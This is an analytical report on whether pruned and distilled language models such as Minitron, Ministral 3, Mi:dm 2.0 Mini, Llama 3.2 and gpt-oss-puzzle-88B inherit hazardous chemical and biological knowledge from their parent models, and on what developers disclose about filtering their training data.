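Developers of pruned models usually name the parent and describe the retraining, but they rarely say whether anyone removed hazardous documents from the parent's training data, so readers can't tell how much hazardous knowledge the pruned model could have inherited. One exception is a model that NVIDIA pruned from OpenAI's gpt-oss, because OpenAI has said that it filtered the parent's data. Tests for chemical and biological risk are also scarce, and Meta assessed these risks in its smallest Llama models from tests of much larger ones.

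### The lineages

NVIDIA describes the Minitron models pruned from Nemotron-4 15B and Llama 3.1 8B in a blog post and in its papers. The Korean telecommunications company KT describes pruning its own parent model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). The main source for Llama 3.2 is Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, which covers both the 1B and 3B models. NVIDIA's researchers describe the gpt-oss descendant in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026).

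| Student | Parent | Parameters removed | Retraining | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | 47% | 94 billion tokens | Parent |
| Minitron 4B | Nemotron-4 15B, through Minitron 8B | 73% | 94 billion tokens | Nemotron-4 15B |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 94 billion tokens | Corrected parent |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | 31% | 380 billion tokens | Corrected parent |
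| Ministral 3 14B, 8B and 3B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 42%, 67% and 88% | 1 to 3 trillion tokens | Parent |
| Mi:dm 2.0 Mini (2.3B) | Mi:dm 2.0 Base (11.5B) | 80% | About 330 billion tokens (estimate) | Parent and a 5B model |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Bielik-11B-v3.0 | 33% | 8,000 steps | Parent |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% and 85% | Up to 9 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | gpt-oss-120B | About 25% | 84 billion tokens | Parent |

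Meta calls the small Llama models derivatives of Llama 3.1, but its model card doesn't name the parent that was pruned, so the 85% for the 1B model assumes that it came from the 8B model, as the 3B model did. Muralidharan and colleagues say the Minitron models were pruned directly from the 15B parent, but the blog post shows the 4B model coming from the 8B one.

KT gives the compute for Mi:dm 2.0 Mini instead of a token count. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

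tokens ≈ 4.57 × 10²¹ / (6 × 2.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 330 billion.

The true number would be lower if KT's figure includes training the 5B model between the parent and the student.

The parent may also have been initialized from another model. KT trained an 8-billion-parameter model from random weights, duplicated some of its middle layers to make an 11.5-billion-parameter model, and trained that further on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. Mi:dm 2.0 Mini descends from three earlier models. If KT had begun filtering only when it enlarged the model, hazardous knowledge from the first stage could still have reached Mini. A statement about filtering has to cover every training stage since the weights were last random to be useful.

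In all these families the parent is also a teacher, so pruned models are ordinarily made by both pruning a parent and distilling from it. Researchers haven't measured hazardous knowledge in models made this way. Mistral used the 24B parent as the teacher during pretraining because, according to *Ministral 3*, it was a better teacher at that stage than the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3, which helped only in post-training.

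NVIDIA has made other models by compression. Bercovich and colleagues report that it compressed Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models for its Llama-Nemotron series, and Kinas and colleagues give Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 as another example.

### What developers disclose about filtering

If a report doesn't mention a hazard filter, the developer may have kept hazardous documents in the data or removed them without saying so. None of the developers below states that it kept them, and the parent's documentation might describe a filter that the student's report doesn't repeat. A student's report alone is therefore not enough to call the parent unfiltered.

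| Student | What its developer writes about the parent's data | What its developer writes about the retraining data | Tests listed for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B and 4B | NVIDIA's own curated dataset, no hazard filter mentioned | Drawn from the parent's data | General ability |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B and Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | Proprietary, and NVIDIA had no access | NVIDIA's curated dataset, no hazard filter mentioned | General ability |
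| Ministral 3 | No hazard filter mentioned | No hazard filter mentioned | General ability |
| Mi:dm 2.0 Mini | Filters for quality, toxicity and personal data | Sampled from the parent's later training data | General ability, everyday safety and attempts to bypass refusals |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | No hazard filter mentioned | Curated Polish and English text, no hazard filter mentioned | General ability, including medical questions |
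| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | No hazard filter mentioned | "A new mix of publicly available online data" | General ability and safety, with chemical and biological risk judged from larger models |

A developer that prunes another company's model may not know whether the parent's training data was filtered. Sreenivas and colleagues could have described a filter on their own dataset, but only Meta and Mistral could say what had gone into Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. NVIDIA had the training data for Nemotron-4, and KT controlled every stage of its own model lineage. Those two companies could still search the original data for hazardous documents, which would at least establish which of them the parents were trained on.

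KT's account is the most detailed, but it leaves open whether KT removed hazardous knowledge from the training data. The pipeline for Korean web pages has eight stages, including a classifier for toxic and biased content, and discards over 80% of the raw text. For English, KT chose public datasets that already had quality ratings and inspected samples by hand. It doesn't mention a filter for weapons-related science in either language. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to catch a virology paper, because the paper contains no insults or obscenities.

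Quality filters could increase the share of hazardous science in training data. KT kept text that was coherent and complete, and one of its classifiers looked for educational value. A well-written virology paper should do well on all of these criteria. KT also found that early versions of its model were weak in physics, chemistry and biology, and generated textbook-style documents to strengthen those subjects. A developer's description of its data as high quality is therefore no reassurance about hazardous knowledge.

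KT also used a language model to rewrite some of the web pages it had rejected, extracting the useful content, and then passed the rewritten versions through the same filters. A developer with a hazard filter would need to run it on rewritten pages too, since a rewritten page could contain the hazardous facts without the terms that had triggered the filter.

Ordinary benchmark scores can't show whether a parent's training data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered their model's MMLU score by less than two points, which would be too little to distinguish from the effects of other differences between two companies' models. Questions on the removed subject would be more informative, but a high score wouldn't show whether the student had inherited the knowledge or learned it from unfiltered retraining text.

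### How long the inherited weights had to fade

The amount of retraining varies by a factor of almost 100, which matters because knowledge fades with further training. The batch sizes that Sreenivas and colleagues report imply that Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B trained for about 10,000 steps and Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B for about 60,000. Bielik-Minitron trained for 8,000 steps.

The weight-decay formula gives a rough idea of how much of the starting weights remains. The learning rate in these runs fell along a cosine curve, so its average was about halfway between its highest and lowest values. For Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, that average is 0.000055. With a weight decay of 0.1, which is a common setting but an assumption here,

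w_0 ≈ exp(−0.1 × 0.000055 × 10,000) ≈ 0.95.

About 95% of each inherited weight would remain in the final sum. The same calculation gives about 94% for Bielik-Minitron and 74% for Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B. These percentages suggest that the three students are still similar to their parents, though they don't measure how much knowledge survives.

The starting weights should contribute much less directly to Ministral 3 and Llama 3.2 than to the Minitron models. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and 4 million tokens per step, training on 1 trillion tokens would reduce their direct contribution to about 8%, 3 trillion to less than 0.1%, and 9 trillion to practically nothing. Meta and Mistral may have used other settings, but the difference from the Minitron models is large enough that it would remain even if these estimates were somewhat wrong.

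Any hazardous knowledge that Llama 3.2 got from larger models may have come more from its teachers than from its starting weights. Meta used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets, and producing those outputs took 86,000 GPU hours. The student could have relearned from these targets a hazardous fact that had faded from its weights. It could also have learned the fact from the 9 trillion training tokens, if they contained it.

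### Judging a small model by tests of a larger one

Meta did not report separate chemical or biological tests of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. It had run uplift tests on Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, which measure whether people can plan or carry out an attack meaningfully better with the model than without it. Meta reasoned that these tests also cover the 1B and 3B models because they are "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". It used similar reasoning for cyberattacks, based on tests of the 405B model. The model card doesn't give the results of the chemical and biological tests.

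This is a reasonable argument for an upper limit on how dangerous the small models are. If a model with 405 billion parameters gives an attacker little help, a model with 1 billion that learned from larger models in the same family will probably give less. The limit isn't strict, because the small models also trained on a new mix of data, which could contain hazardous documents that the larger models weren't trained on. But a small model would have to learn unusually well from those documents to become more dangerous than the much larger models.

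If the larger model did provide meaningful help, its test result wouldn't show whether the student does, and the developer would have to test the student or assume that it does too. The argument also doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge the student inherited. A student could keep nearly all of its parent's hazardous facts and still pass because the parent wasn't good enough at planning to make them useful.

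A small model can also comply with harmful requests more often than its parent. KT tested Mi:dm 2.0 Mini and its parent with more than 30 techniques for getting around refusals, which succeeded 52.5% of the time against Mini and 36.7% against the parent. In another test, using realistic requests in categories such as harmful content and legal risks, 17% of the small model's answers were unsafe, compared with 8% of the parent's. These tests didn't cover chemical or biological weapons, and they measured behaviour, not knowledge. Still, a developer who tested only the parent would have underestimated how often the small model complies.

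Testing the student directly can also mislead if the developer tests the wrong version. On Meta's model card, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B scores 32.2% on MMLU, only seven points above guessing, while the version trained to follow instructions scores 49.3%. The scoring rules may differ slightly, and post-training could have taught the model some facts, but post-training probably did more to help the model use what it already knew in a multiple-choice test. A developer who ran WMDP only on the base model might wrongly conclude that it knew almost nothing about hazardous biology.

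### What ordinary knowledge tests suggest

Without tests of hazardous knowledge in released student models, the closest evidence is their scores on ordinary facts. Mistral's scores are the most useful because they cover three students of one parent. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to write an answer, while MMLU gives it four options to choose from.

| Test | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Ministral 3 14B | Ministral 3 8B | Ministral 3 3B |
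|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.0% | 79.4% | 76.1% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA | 79.3% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 59.2% |
| Natural Questions | 34.4% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 21.9% |

The 3B model has about an eighth of the parent's parameters. It reaches 82% of the parent's above-chance score on MMLU, 75% of its TriviaQA score and 64% of its Natural Questions score. The drop is larger on the two tests that require written answers than on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. The same pattern appeared in the experiments on pruning without retraining. Bielik-Minitron, which lost only a third of its parent's parameters, kept 88.3% of its parent's accuracy on Polish medical questions.

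These figures probably overstate what a student would keep of a subject that a filter had removed from its retraining text, because Mistral's retraining ran to trillions of tokens and could have retaught the 3B model much of its trivia. But the figures show that a 3-billion-parameter model can store a great deal of factual knowledge, so small size alone is a poor reason to expect hazardous facts to be missing.

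### Why comparisons with other small models don't isolate inheritance

None of the test lists in the second table includes WMDP. NVIDIA, Mistral, KT and Meta have published model weights, so an outsider could run WMDP on their student models and on models of the same size trained from scratch. The results would help judge what the released models know, but they couldn't show where that knowledge came from.

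Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, which NVIDIA pruned from Mistral NeMo, scores 69.5% on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, scores 65.3%. If the pruned model had a similar lead on WMDP, the extra knowledge might have come from Mistral NeMo's weights, from its outputs during retraining, or from NVIDIA's dataset. Meta's data might also have contained less virology. If the pruned model scored lower, it could still have inherited a lot, because Llama might have learned even more from its own data.

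Comparing two models from the same company does not isolate the effect of pruning. Nemotron-3 8B belongs to an earlier generation than Minitron 8B and had different training data, so the gap between their scores reflects other changes between the generations as well as pruning. The gap also depends on the test. Minitron 8B scores nine points higher on MMLU, but the two are nearly equal on ARC-Challenge, at 52.6% and 52.8%.

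While developing its method, KT ran a closer comparison of two 1.8-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, one trained from scratch and one pruned and distilled from a larger model using less than a quarter of the compute. The pruned model scored 42.5% on MMLU, while the model trained from scratch scored 26.9%, barely above guessing. But on Natural Questions the pruned model scored 9.4% and the other 9.9%. If the pruned model had inherited many more facts, it should have done better there too. Part of its lead on MMLU may instead reflect skill with multiple-choice questions, and a comparison on WMDP, which is also multiple-choice, could have the same problem.

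KT's two models also differed in both their starting weights and their use of a teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues used a better design to study how quickly students improve. They compared four versions of the 8-billion-parameter student:

| Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|
| Random | Distillation |
| Parent's, with parts removed at random | Distillation |
| Parent's, with the least important parts removed | Ordinary training on text |
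| Parent's, with the least important parts removed | Distillation |

The first and last versions have the same teacher, so any difference between them comes from the starting weights, while the last two have the same starting weights and differ only in their teacher. NVIDIA measured only general progress in training. Running WMDP on versions like these would separate the two sources of inheritance in a realistic model, if someone first filtered the retraining text. Otherwise all four versions could learn the hazardous material directly from that text, which would hide part of the difference.

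### A student that inherits a filter

OpenAI, by contrast, filtered the pretraining data of its gpt-oss models for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. NVIDIA then compressed gpt-oss-120B into gpt-oss-puzzle-88B. The compressed model isn't small, at 88 billion parameters, but it shows how the effect of a filter can pass from one company's model to another's.

Bercovich and colleagues removed a quarter of the parent's feed-forward experts. They measured how much each layer's output changed when they took out one expert at a time, and kept more experts in the early layers, where removing them did more damage. They also limited 8 of the 18 attention layers that covered the whole text to the most recent 8,192 tokens. They then trained the pruned model on 84 billion tokens to match its parent, and afterward used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general reasoning. The resulting model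 matches or slightly exceeds the parent's average accuracy on their tests.

NVIDIA kept the remaining experts frozen during both stages of training. Removing a quarter of the experts shrank the model by about a quarter, so the experts must hold nearly all of its parameters. Most of the student's weights are therefore exact copies of weights that OpenAI trained on filtered data, and NVIDIA's training could not have added hazardous knowledge to them.

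The other two routes also lead back to the filtered parent, which was the teacher and wrote the answers in the retraining text. NVIDIA took the prompts from an existing dataset aimed at mathematics, code, reasoning and following instructions. A prompt could contain a hazardous fact that the parent didn't know, but such prompts are probably rare in a dataset of that kind. NVIDIA could thus benefit from OpenAI's filter without building its own. Others that start from gpt-oss-120B could too, including Multiverse Computing, which compressed it to make HyperNova-60B.

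If OpenAI's filter missed some hazardous documents and gpt-oss learned from them, the experts that NVIDIA kept in the student model may still contain that knowledge. NVIDIA froze those experts during retraining, so the retraining could not overwrite it.
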